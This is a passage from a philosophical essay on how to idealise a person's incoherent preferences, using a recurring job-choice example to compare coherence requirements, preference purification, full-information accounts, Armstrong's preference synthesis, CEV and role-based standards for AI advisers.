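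Suppose she does remove it. Her new ranking might express what she valued all along, or she might have made it up during the conversation. We can't tell which from its consistency, and an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec helps to explain why. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), they found that an arbitrary number could shift how much people said things were worth to them, but that each person's valuations were still orderly relative to one another.

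Suppose a shop assistant mentions a low number to one customer, who then values an ordinary bottle of wine at 10 dollars and a better one at 15. He mentions a high number to another customer with the same tastes, who then values the bottles at 20 and 30 dollars. Both would pay 50% more for the better bottle, and neither customer's preferences contain a cycle or a gap. An economist who watched only one of them shop could draw a regular demand curve and conclude that it described what that customer had always thought wine was worth. The economist would discover the mistake only by comparing the two customers, or by learning what one of them would have said after hearing the other number.

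Some of the customers' answers may still reflect values they already had. Both rank the better wine first, and if people do so whatever number they hear, that ranking probably didn't come from the number. The number does change how much they would pay for wine.

The job chooser needs to know this kind of trade-off, because her best job is A or C depending on whether a point of interest is worth more or less than 400 dollars a year to her. If an adviser first asks whether she would give up 300 dollars for an extra point, she might settle near that figure, and if he starts with 500 dollars, she might settle near that. Either ranking would be transitive and complete, she could explain it by a sensible rule, and she might confirm it a month later, even though her choice of job would have depended on the adviser's opening number.

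The same doubt applies to people who revise their choices in an experiment. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the random variation in students' choices fell by 70 per cent by the end of the second session, and found no sign that the students had become more or less cautious on average. That makes it less likely that the procedure pushed everyone in one direction. But the average would also have stayed the same if half the students had arbitrarily settled on more caution and half on less.

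A better test would give similar people different starting numbers, let them reflect for a long time, and see whether their answers converged. If they did, the starting numbers would no longer determine the result. If the answers still differed, each person might have coherent values after reflection that they didn't have before.

### Correcting choices with a formula

Economists often can't ask people to reconsider their choices, so some correct the choices instead. They attribute certain patterns in people's choices to known psychological errors, remove their effects, and treat what remains as the person's real preferences. Critics call this *preference purification*. It is a form of idealisation in which the economist reflects in the person's place.

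Health economics provides a simple example. To measure how bad an illness is, a researcher may ask a patient to choose between living with it for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills her. The researcher changes the odds until she has no preference. Suppose this happens when the treatment has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of killing her. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, then according to expected utility theory:

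u(illness) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

But people don't usually treat a 90 per cent chance as nine-tenths of a certainty. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed a formula for the weight w(p) that people give to a probability p of winning something:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.61 for a typical person. Raising 0.9 to the power 0.61 gives about 0.938, and doing the same to 0.1 gives about 0.245. These add up to 1.183, which becomes about 1.318 when raised to the power 1/0.61. So w(0.9) is 0.938 divided by 1.318, or about 0.71. If the patient weighted the odds like this, her indifference means that:

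u(illness) = 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 = 0.71

Her answer made the illness look mild, on this view, only because she gave a 10 per cent risk of death the weight of a 29 per cent risk. (This calculation sets aside loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, which would call for a further correction.)

If health officials multiply years of life by these utilities, ten years with the illness count as 9 healthy years before the correction and 7.1 after it. A cure that lasts ten years is then worth 2.9 healthy years instead of 1, so it might get funding it would otherwise have missed.

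The correction can also favour a choice the patient would refuse. Suppose a surgeon offers her an operation with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death. She would refuse, because she was indifferent at 90 per cent. But the operation's expected utility is 0.80, which is more than 0.71, so her purified preferences favour it.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed corrections of this type. They assumed that expected utility theory is the right standard for making decisions even though people don't follow it. On that assumption, probability weighting is an error, and the patient is better off if her doctors remove it. Without it, the formula describes how she feels about risk and gives nobody a reason to override her. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, makes a similar point about bias research in general. A bias is a departure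 from some norm, so researchers have to show that the norm is sensible for the case at hand before they can accuse people of bias.

The experiments on reflection give this assumption little support. Someone who weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman describe can have transitive preferences while violating independence, and people seem much readier to stand by violations of independence than of transitivity. If many people still choose as Allais did after hearing the case against it, it is risky to assume that this patient would disown her caution.

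A more practical problem is that the figure of 0.61 comes from other people's choices between gambles for money, and this patient may weight a risk of death quite differently. Her doctors could avoid both problems by explaining the calculation and asking whether she thinks she gave the risk too much weight. Some patients would probably say yes. If she understands the odds and says no, the doctors need a better reason for using 0.71 than that it makes her preferences fit the theory.

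### The agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) think that purification relies on a mistaken picture of people. An economist who calls a choice an error assumes that the person has true preferences which the choice failed to express. Since those preferences are supposed to be coherent and the choices aren't, the economist in effect treats each person as containing a perfectly rational agent whose wishes get distorted before they become choices. Psychology explains how people's attention, moods and habits produce their choices, but its explanations don't include a consistent agent inside the person.

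DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* illustrates the dispute with an example that both sides use. Joe must choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria, and he is more likely to take whichever is displayed more prominently. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supposes that Joe cares more about his health and appearance than about the pleasure of eating cake, and that he deeply regrets his occasional binges. If so, it seems that Joe truly prefers fruit and sometimes mistakenly takes cake because of how it is displayed.

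Infante and his co-authors fill in the story differently. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks small pleasures matter, and that there is a time to be disciplined and a time to be spontaneous. At the counter he has to decide which sort of occasion this is. He sees the cake, thinks about pleasure, and chooses the cake over the fruit. Later, in front of a mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets his choice. Anyone who says he truly prefers the fruit has to say that he reasoned badly at the counter and well at the mirror. But he had the facts right both times and was only attending to different things he cares about.

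This objection seems too strong if it is meant to cover every correction. A student who hasn't noticed that two successive 50 per cent chances make a 25 per cent chance has made a mistake, and we can explain what she would choose after doing the sum without positing an inner agent. The objection is strongest when the economist corrects someone who has made no mistake about the facts, such as a patient who understands the odds and still fears a 10 per cent risk of death.

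In his 2016 reply, as Benjamin and colleagues report it, Hausman argues that economists can usefully attribute to people preferences that don't vary with context, without claiming that these really exist in anyone. He treats a purified preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to her. He adds that attributing such preferences would be of little use if nobody could learn about them from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about them, and cite Ferreira's (2020) related defence of treating the choices people confirm as a guide to their welfare. DesRoches answers that Joe may have a lasting commitment to his health, by which he could judge his choice at the counter.

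Hausman's reply is good, but it makes purification much more modest. The economist now proposes a ranking that the person can reject, rather than claiming to have discovered a hidden one. If he tells the patient that her purified preferences favour the operation, and she replies that they leave out how much she minds the risk, she has disputed his account, and he can't use the formula to overrule her.

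It also leaves Joe's case unresolved, because he might affirm one account at the cafeteria counter and another at the mirror. Asking him somewhere quieter may not settle the matter, since he will be attending to something there too. If he would give the same answer in nearly every setting except the cafeteria, it would be fair to treat choosing the cake as a lapse. But if his answers keep changing with what he has in mind, any single ranking will leave out something he cares about.

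The job chooser can dispute a ranking too. If she sees her cycle, agrees that small sums add up, and decides that A is best, an idealiser can rank A first with her approval. But if she says that the cycle is how she compares jobs, she has rejected a coherent ranking as an account of her values.

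## Idealising by information, reasons or the person's own endorsement

The job chooser can reject a coherent ranking and still be wrong about the jobs. She may have misread a salary, or never thought about what dull work feels like after five years. An idealiser who no longer requires coherence needs another way to correct these mistakes, which could be better information, good reasons, or the job chooser's own views about how to settle her conflicts. A more recent proposal is based on people's plans instead of their individual choices.

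### The informed adviser

Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) gave the best-known versions of the information test. On Railton's version, quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by crazy88, what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she looked at her present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. Vividness matters because she could know that job C involves checking invoices without imagining what it is like to check thousands of them.

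Railton's informed self gives advice, as Smith's fully rational self does. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what the informed self can reasonably want a person to want depends on what it could reliably tell her. Suppose it knows that the firm offering job C will collapse next year, though everything the job chooser can find out suggests that the firm is sound. It would be irrational for her to turn against C without knowing a reason to, and her informed self can't want her to be irrational. So it can reasonably want her to turn against C only if it could reliably tell her about the collapse.

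Information can create a cycle as well as remove one. Suppose the job chooser had first heard that C pays 60,900 dollars. No pay gap would then reach 1,000 dollars, so she would go by interest and rank A first, B second and C third. When she learns that C pays 61,600, she starts to prefer C to A, and her preferences become circular. If she then discovers that A comes with free travel worth 700 dollars a year, the gap between A and C shrinks to 900 and the cycle disappears. Someone who idealises by information alone has to accept the resulting preferences, whether or not they are circular.

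Railton also requires that the informed self make no "lapses of instrumental rationality", and a defender of coherence could say that a preference cycle is such a lapse. But the defender would then need the money pump or some other argument to show this, because the informed self's information does not.

### Too many lives to compare

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel calls the whole approach unworkable. As crazy88's post summarises his argument, people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The informed self might therefore live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life is very different from living it with the outlook one had at the time. The process might also drive her mad, or she might see her actual self as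 we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury and decide that this self would be better off dead.

Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different informed self for each moment, and these selves may disagree. Murphy (1999) quotes his underlying worry that our limitations help shape how we value things. If so, removing those limitations may not give a clearer view of what the person values.

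Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that no single adviser could fully appreciate and compare the different lives a person might lead. Kurt Norlin, who reviewed the article, explains that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't give anyone new tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop. On her view, anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to awkward problems, not that one is impossible.

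A month in each office wouldn't change the job chooser much, but 20 years might. After 20 years in job A, she might not see why anyone would take dull work for a slightly better salary. After 20 years in job C, she might have a mortgage and little patience with people who talk about fulfilment. She could also come to prefer the job she didn't take. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who would prefer being unmarried if he married, and would prefer being married if he didn't. His preferences could be perfectly coherent within each life and still give him no stable standard for choosing between the two.

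One reply is the "parliamentary model" described in the LessWrong post and inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this model, informed versions of a person, who have developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote on her choices and trade with one another. The post suggests that an AI might learn enough about her values in this way to act well, but doesn't claim that their decision would define what is good for her.

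However, voting can bring the cycle back. Suppose one version of the job chooser ranks the jobs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is coherent, but two of the three versions prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has the same cycle as the actual job chooser. The three might still settle on one job by bargaining over something else they care about, such as where to live.

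Another reply is to demand less of the adviser. Gwern's post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and concludes that it depends on the premise that an adviser must never err. No method of judging lives could meet that standard. If the adviser can make mistakes, she can also have gaps in her knowledge or sometimes contradict herself. One commenter adds that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, we can say that neither life is better. This seems a good answer for anyone who already no longer requires preferences to be complete.

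Another option is to limit what the adviser knows. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about the options. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, one adviser might have a single outlook. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Don Loeb objected to a similar restriction because it would make a person's good depend implausibly on the science of her day. Someone who smoked in 1900 could hardly have known what it did to her lungs, but it still harmed her. So the limit makes the adviser easier to imagine but leaves some of the most serious mistakes uncorrected.

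### Looking at the jobs themselves

An idealiser might do better to drop the adviser and look at what makes the options worth wanting. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests starting from the information test. If we learned why informed people want what they want, and the explanation was things like fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, we could look for those directly.

Philosophers such as Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon go further. On their view, people have reason to want things because of what those things are like, not because they would want them under some special conditions. The corresponding test keeps a preference if the features of its objects support it. This test excludes several preferences that coherence couldn't. The initial letter of an employer's name is no reason to take a job, so a preference for jobs in alphabetical order fails. Pain hurts as much on a Tuesday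 as on a Wednesday, so the preferences of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays fail too.

The job chooser is a harder case, because each of her preferences has some support, from either interest or pay, and the idealiser has to ask how much. Suppose there is a fact about how much support each preference has, and that one extra point on her interest rating is worth 500 dollars a year in pay. At that rate, her preference for C over A lacks sufficient support, and without that preference she has no cycle.

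This correction does not rely on coherence. Her reasons determine which option she should prefer in each pair, and the resulting preferences are transitive because a point of interest is worth the same in every comparison. If its worth varied with the options being compared, as Temkin thinks the importance of a pain's length may, she could respond correctly to her reasons and still have cyclic preferences.

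An obvious objection is that someone has to know where the figure of 500 dollars comes from. Many philosophers idealise because they hope to explain what is good for a person in terms of what she would want. If the idealiser must already know which features matter and how much, she is assuming the facts that idealisation was supposed to supply.

Someone who believes in independent reasons can accept this. She would use idealisation only to find out what the reasons are, just as people keep a watch charged so that they can tell the time. Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes at length, even allows that people's motivations might always match their reasons without creating them. A believer in independent reasons doesn't need to know every reason before she starts. Even without a complete theory of value, we can be sure that a damp office counts against a job and that the employer's initials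 don't.

This defence works against the alphabetical ranking, but it doesn't establish the 500-dollar figure. There may be no fact about what interesting work is worth to everyone, because it matters more to some people than to others. If its worth to the job chooser depends on her, the verdict on her cycle does too, and the idealiser has to ask her.

### Letting the person decide

Asking the person herself is also attractive because it connects the account of her good to her own concerns. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need have no connection with what motivates her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based theories to the thought that the standards for judging a person's life must not be wholly alien to her.

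Rosati thinks that informed advisers can fail this test. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt remark hurts people, and a person without empathy may not care what such an adviser wants for her. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-lover would order the chocolate pie. Rosati also objects that the information test identifies a person with her present motives, although her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count those ideals among her motives. If we do, the idealiser can also use her views about her own desires.

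Stuart Armstrong has worked out how a machine might use such views. His research agenda, the subject of the podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), starts from "partial preferences", which compare two situations in one respect and hold everything else fixed, as when someone thinks that she would rather be rich than poor. The job chooser has at least two partial preferences, one for more interesting work and one for more pay. Each has a weight, and an AI would add up the weighted preferences to get an overall ranking.

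People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous or more consistent. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose the job chooser's weights make a point of interest worth 380 dollars a year, which puts job C first. If she also wishes she cared less about money, and this lowers the weight of pay by a tenth, a point becomes worth about 422 dollars and job A comes first. A strong preference can still outweigh a weak meta-preference, so someone who loves a particular person needn't stop because of a vague wish to live by some formal code.

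Armstrong limits the machine to short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create the preferences it was meant to discover. He also says the result should be adequate rather than elegant, since an idealiser who wants elegance may discard things the person cares about.

Armstrong's scheme still makes everyone coherent. A weighted sum gives each job a number, so it removes the cycle in the job chooser's preferences whether or not she wanted to keep it. He defends this by arguing that utility functions tend to survive when an agent can change its own values, whereas other preferences may drift until they happen to settle. That is a reason to build a machine with stable goals, but it doesn't show that a person who would rather live with a conflict has made a mistake.

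A purer version of the endorsement test would leave that decision to her. Some defenders of Yudkowsky's extrapolation have recently argued that an idealiser should point out a person's inconsistencies and ask how she wants to resolve them, because making her values cohere is her choice. One of their examples is someone who values heat in her mouth and doesn't know that chillies and hot soup produce it in different ways. When she finds out, she might value spiciness, warmth, both or neither. The job chooser could likewise set a price on how interesting a job is, compare all three jobs at once, or keep her cycle and draw lots. Whatever she chose after understanding the problem would count as her idealised view.

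But her views about how to resolve conflicts may conflict too. She may want a simple way to compare jobs but also want to lose nothing that matters to her. Armstrong gives a similar case in which someone wants a simple moral system but also believes that values are fragile and need preserving. Some meta-preferences apply to themselves. "Give less weight to simple principles" is itself a simple principle, so by its own standard it should get less weight. Armstrong avoids most such loops by ranking meta-preferences in levels, so that each one applies only to those below it, but he admits that the self-referring ones remain a problem.

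The order in which values are idealised may also matter. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that one could start with people's everyday values and fit them to their meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and adjust the rest. He doesn't know which would work better, and he doubts that there is a "true essence of human value" that would show which order was right.

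The best reply is that a conflict among higher-order views is a decisive objection only if the person must end up with one answer. If the job chooser can leave a conflict about jobs unresolved, she can leave a conflict about methods unresolved too. Her idealised values will then give less guidance, and whoever acts for her will sometimes have to choose without it. An idealiser who picks the method for her doesn't avoid this problem, because the answer then partly expresses the idealiser's own preferences. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith reaches a similar view from the person's own perspective. He thinks she can't always aim to match the self she would become, and that at some point "you must actively create yourself".

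### Choices that fit a plan

A person who can't say how to settle each conflict may still know how she wants her life to go. DesRoches therefore looks for a person's true preferences in her plans. A choice expresses a *values-based preference* if it fits a plan that is based on one of her value commitments. Such a commitment must motivate her, stay fairly stable, and seem justified to her when she reflects on it.

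Suppose the job chooser is committed to challenging work and has planned her career to exclude any job rated below 5 for interest. Only A and B fit that plan, so her preference for C over A is set aside, and she takes A because she prefers it to B. If she is instead committed to supporting her parents and needs 61,000 dollars a year to do it, only C fits. If she has no commitment that bears on the choice, the test gives no answer, and DesRoches accepts that it won't apply to every case.

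DesRoches develops the idea for the case of Joe in the cafeteria, using an argument from the philosopher David Gauthier to show why Joe's plan should overrule his wish for cake at the counter. Suppose Joe will visit the cafeteria 100 times. Each time he is at the counter, he wants cake that day and fruit on the other 99 days. If he acts on that preference every day, he will eat 100 slices of cake. But *even at the counter*, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. So he does worse by a standard he accepts both when planning and at the counter.

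This is a better defence of Joe's true preference than trusting him more when he is in front of a mirror. But it shows only that all fruit is better than all cake, and Joe might prefer 90 pieces of fruit and 10 slices of cake to either. DesRoches allows for this, because a healthy plan can include a limited amount of cake. Even if the plan includes none, Joe may depart from it when his desire is strong enough. By Gauthier's test, a desire is strong enough if Joe would be willing to give in to *every* desire of the same strength. For example, he might be happy to eat cake at every wedding but not every time he passed a cake display.

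Plans still require some coherence, though Joe's separate choices needn't match. He can take fruit on Monday and cake on Tuesday from the same counter, and both choices may fit his plan. But his commitment has to be stable under reflection, and DesRoches says it steadies his preferences because he has brought it into reflective equilibrium with his other views. Taken together, his choices also have to be something he can recognise as healthy eating.

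DesRoches also has Joe rate the outcomes of his plans with a utility function, which would bring back completeness and transitivity. The proposal seems to work without the utility function, because the commitment mainly sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and such a sorting can't contain a cycle. The job chooser could rule out C this way without ranking all the careers she might have.

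A person with two commitments poses a harder problem. If the job chooser wants both work that stretches her and 61,000 dollars a year for her parents, none of the three jobs satisfies both. Someone who insists on coherence would tell her to revise a commitment until the two are compatible. She could also keep both and admit that whichever job she takes will fail one of them. People often describe hard choices this way. DesRoches lets Joe abandon a commitment after further thought, or set it aside for a special occasion, but that doesn't settle which of her two commitments she should abandon or set aside.

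### Mistakes she would never notice

It is easy to endorse correcting a mistake that the person would eventually have found herself. The criteria differ more on mistakes she would never notice, of which there are at least three kinds. The job chooser might never learn that job A's office is full of asbestos. She might never add up the small pay gaps she ignores, although she believes small sums matter. And she might be content to care about nothing that happens to her after 70, which some people would call a mistake about value.

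| Criterion | The asbestos | The small pay gaps | Indifference to life after 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Corrects it | Corrects it if the informed self reasons well | Corrects it only if the facts move her |
| Reasons | Corrects it | Corrects it if small sums do matter | Corrects it if the idealiser is right about her reasons |
| Endorsement | Corrects it only with added information | Corrects it if someone shows her the gaps | Leaves it if she endorses it |
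| Values-based plans | Corrects it only with added information | Corrects it if it spoils a plan | Leaves it unless it spoils a plan |

Only the first two criteria can handle the asbestos case without help from another criterion. Armstrong's scheme removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, and DesRoches assumes that Joe knows the relevant facts about nutrition, so both partly rely on the information test. Even under that test, if the idealiser limits the information to what the job chooser could find out, and she can't test the air, she will still choose the job that exposes her to asbestos.

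Coherence is most useful for the pay gaps, because her cyclic preferences give even an idealiser who knows nothing about the jobs a reason to ask her to look again. None of the four criteria gives a warning that requires so little knowledge. But the warning depends on a cycle, so if she had considered only jobs A and B, she would have overlooked 700 dollars and her preferences would have shown no incoherence.

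If the job chooser knows all the facts and endorses her indifference to her old age, only the reasons test gives grounds for calling her wrong. Armstrong accepts that his own scheme would not correct such values and would turn a selfish person's preferences into a selfish utility function. Subjectivists may answer that the job chooser has made no mistake. People who find that hard to believe have a good reason to prefer the reasons test, but they then rely on the idealiser to know what is worth caring about. If the idealiser is wrong, the job chooser will get a pension plan instead of something she wanted, and nothing in her own values will reveal the mistake.

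## Acting on partial agreement, or without idealised values

Someone who has to act for the job chooser may never find out which way of idealising her values is right. He could do only what every reasonable idealised version of her would accept. Or he could stop looking for her idealised values and ask what she should be free to choose, or what someone in his position is permitted to do.

### Where extrapolations agree

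CEV is the best-known proposal to act only on agreement. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when nobody can predict what a person would want after extrapolation. If a man who thought longer might want to live in Detroit or in Salt Lake City, depending on chance, the machine should leave both options open and wait for him to decide. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too unpredictable, the machine should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

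Yudkowsky considers how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it. A mild and muddled wish shared by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

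This caution is sensible when waiting is safe. But if the job chooser's three offers expire on Friday, a trustee who waits until Saturday to keep her options open will lose all three. In the same essay, Yudkowsky also worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He therefore demoted these rules to optional additions, which the first version of the system should include only if they don't get in the way.

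People can also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 per cent of people would remain selfish after extrapolation. They might accept a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because they would lose nothing by it. He admits that CEV doesn't exclude this. He still refuses to write a list of rights into the system, because he expects he would get some of them wrong and thinks programmers shouldn't decide for everyone. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", who either approves the predicted outcome or stops the machine. The judge would have to rely on her own values, so this protection doesn't come from the agreement.

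### Does more reflection bring agreement?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *CEV*, a post on coherence versus extrapolation, that people may agree less the further one extrapolates them. He compares a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are polite to their neighbours, but a better guide to how they vote and which charities they support. Their ideologies would matter most if each could redesign the universe, and each one's ideal universe would often be hell for the others. Extrapolation makes people more like the people they wish they were, so it draws on the grand ideals they differ on most. Armstrong would therefore first work out what people can agree on, and then extrapolate.

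One commenter replies that people have become more cooperative over history, so extrapolating their values first might make compromise easier. That could produce an agreement, but people who strike a bargain may still want very different things. Another commenter suggests that the machine should predict how people would respond to living through particular situations, instead of asking for their ideals in the abstract. This is a better reply, because a Marxist might discover that he hates living in his utopia. But two people could know exactly what life in each society was like and still disagree about which was better.

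Armstrong's order carries a risk too. In a country where most people accept slavery, someone who looked for agreement first might discard the abolitionists' view before further reflection could persuade others.

The same problem can arise within one person's life. The job chooser could spend 20 years in job A or 20 years in job C. If both of the people she could become count as reasonable extrapolations of her, the trustee gets a wider range of answers by looking further ahead.

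### A range of exchange rates

Suppose careful reflection could lead her to value each point of a job's interest rating at anything from 300 to 500 dollars a year, and every rate in this range is acceptable. If we score each job as before, by its pay plus the value of its interest rating, we get four possible rankings, ignoring ties.

| Dollars per point | Ranking, best job first |
|---|---|
| 300 to 350 | C, B, A |
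| 350 to 400 | C, A, B |
| 400 to 450 | A, C, B |
| 450 to 500 | A, B, C |

The order of every pair of jobs depends on the rate, so a trustee who acts only on agreement can't rank any of the three above another. He can still turn down bad offers, such as a job that paid 60,000 dollars and rated 4 for interest, because it would score below A, B and C at every rate.

If the trustee has to accept one of the three jobs, he could exclude a job only when some other job beats it at every rate, which excludes none of them. Or he could consider only jobs that come first at some rate, which excludes B. Every acceptable version of her agrees that B isn't the best job, but they disagree about which job is better than B. So the trustee excludes B if he looks for agreement about the whole set, but not if he looks for agreement about each pair.

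There is a case for B, even though no version of her would choose it. If he takes A and her rate is really 300 dollars, she is 400 dollars a year worse off, by her own reckoning, than with C. If he takes C and her rate is 500, she loses the same amount by not having A. With B, she never loses more than 300 dollars a year. A trustee who mainly wants to avoid a large mistake could reasonably choose B.

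But he could also toss a coin between A and C. Their average score is 100 dollars above B's at every rate. If she judges gambles by their average scores, the coin toss beats B whatever her rate is, and he should exclude B after all. To defend B, he would have to say that she cares more about avoiding a large loss than about the average.

That defence also assumes that she has a rate he doesn't know. If she has no rate, and A and C are incommensurable, it is hard to see what loss he would be protecting her from.

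### Counting what she chooses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, apply a similar idea to the choices people actually make. Their rule ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They think her choices can guide others simply because they are hers, so they don't ask what she was trying to achieve.

Suppose the job chooser follows her usual rule when she has two offers, and takes A when she has all three.

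| Jobs on offer | Job she takes |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

She never takes B when she could have A, so A ranks above B. She never takes C when she could have B, so B ranks above C. She takes C over A when she has only those two offers, but takes A when she has all three, so the rule leaves A and C unranked relative to each other, which removes the cycle. The ranking isn't transitive, because transitivity would put A above C, but a trustee can still use it, because A is the only job with no other job ranked above it.

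Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle, provided that the economist counts at least one choice from every finite set of options and the person always chooses something. Suppose the rule ranked job A above job B, B above C, and C above A, and she had to choose from all three. She couldn't take B because A would be available, C because B would be available, or A because C would be available. But she has to take one of them, so the rule can't have ranked the jobs in a circle.

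The result therefore depends on counting her choice from all three jobs. If the economist counts only her choices between pairs, the cycle comes back. If he counts everything except her choice between A and C, the rule ranks A first, B second and C third. Whichever job she chooses from the full set will be the only one with nothing ranked above it. This seems reasonable for a trustee who faces the same three offers, though it gives one decision a lot of influence.

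She might also take A from the full set on Monday and C on Tuesday. If the economist counts both days, B no longer ranks above C, and the only ranking left is A above B. He gets fewer rankings as he counts more of her behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel accept that someone who counted every conceivable choice might learn almost nothing about what to do, and they allow economists to leave out some choices, such as manipulated ones.

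The rule can't identify those choices, though. For example, the customer would pay up to 10 dollars for a bottle of wine after hearing a low number and up to 20 after hearing a high one. If both answers count, the wine ranks above 8 dollars and below 25, but the rule can't rank it against 15. That seems a fair summary of what the customer has shown. An economist who wants a single price must decide which number distorted the customer's answer, but the two answers don't show which one did.

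A similar problem arises if Joe chooses fruit for lunch the day before but cake at the counter. One could trust the earlier choice because he wasn't tempted when he made it, or the later one because he didn't fully appreciate the cake until then. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone can't settle which to trust, and that an economist can count both and leave fruit and cake unranked.

The rule does not protect against harmful choices that a person makes consistently. For Parfit's man, it ranks agony on a Tuesday above mild pain on a Wednesday, because that is what he always chooses.

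### Opportunity without a ranking

The economist Robert Sugden would give up the ranking as well. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he defends consumers' freedom to get what they want, without assuming that their preferences are coherent. On this criterion, people should have the opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes the kind of person this view assumes, a "responsible agent" who regards her future preferences as her own, even if she can't predict them or wishes they were different. The job chooser might take A this year and move to C next year. She needn't explain the change to anyone, because she was free to do what she wanted both times. If she is in hospital, her trustee should try to keep the offers open until she can choose for herself.

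Her cyclic preferences don't prevent any of this, but the criterion also doesn't protect her from the recruiter. She wanted each job when she paid for it, so each swap was an opportunity she used. In Sugden's 2004 model, traders compete to profit from people with inconsistent preferences, and the resulting market still satisfies the criterion. Competition might lower the recruiter's fee from 10 dollars to little more than the cost of the paperwork, but she could still pay three small fees to end up where she started.

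Christian Schubert objected that people sometimes want *fewer* opportunities. A gambler might buy software that blocks betting sites, but in a free market another firm could sell him a way round it. Only a law against the second product would make the first one reliable. Sugden accepts that some people want such constraints, for instance to resist addictive products, and that the criterion may need to change to allow for them. But he thinks that most people with inconsistent preferences do not want to constrain themselves, and that critics pay too much attention to the exceptions.

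That is probably true of most shopping. It's a weaker defence where a firm makes money by creating the preference it then satisfies. The shop assistant who mentions a high number leaves his customer free to walk away, so his trick doesn't violate the criterion. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction that makes too little use of what psychologists know. Sugden can deal better with people who harm others, because he looks for principles that each person could accept. Caligula's victims would hardly accept a principle that gave him the opportunity to torture them.

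In *Respect for what?*, Grill thinks Sugden is wrong to respect only choices. John Stuart Mill described a man who is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. The man chooses to cross, but he doesn't want to fall into the river, so someone who stops him acts on what he wants. Grill would respect both choices and preferences, giving more weight to preferences that are informed and coherent.

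This gives coherence an attractive middle role, in which some of a person's preferences count for more but the others still count. But it doesn't help much with a cycle, because coherence alone can't show which of the job chooser's preferences deserve the extra weight.

### Rules for a role

A trustee might also ask what trustees are supposed to do. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. This differs from the common approach of aligning AI with people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

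A program that gives careers advice, for example, might have to point out the cycle in the job chooser's preferences, reveal any commission from the recruiter, and leave the decision to her. It could do all this without working out which job is best for her or having a utility function of its own. Tan and colleagues think it's enough for such a system's preferences to be *locally* coherent. The program could consistently prefer accurate job descriptions to misleading ones without having preferences about the rest of the world.

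Roles can also set limits that coherence can't. Tan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable. A standard for careers advisers could forbid them to help Caligula find work as a torturer, and they could follow it without first proving that his values are mistaken. Another standard could forbid them to influence people by opening with an arbitrary number.

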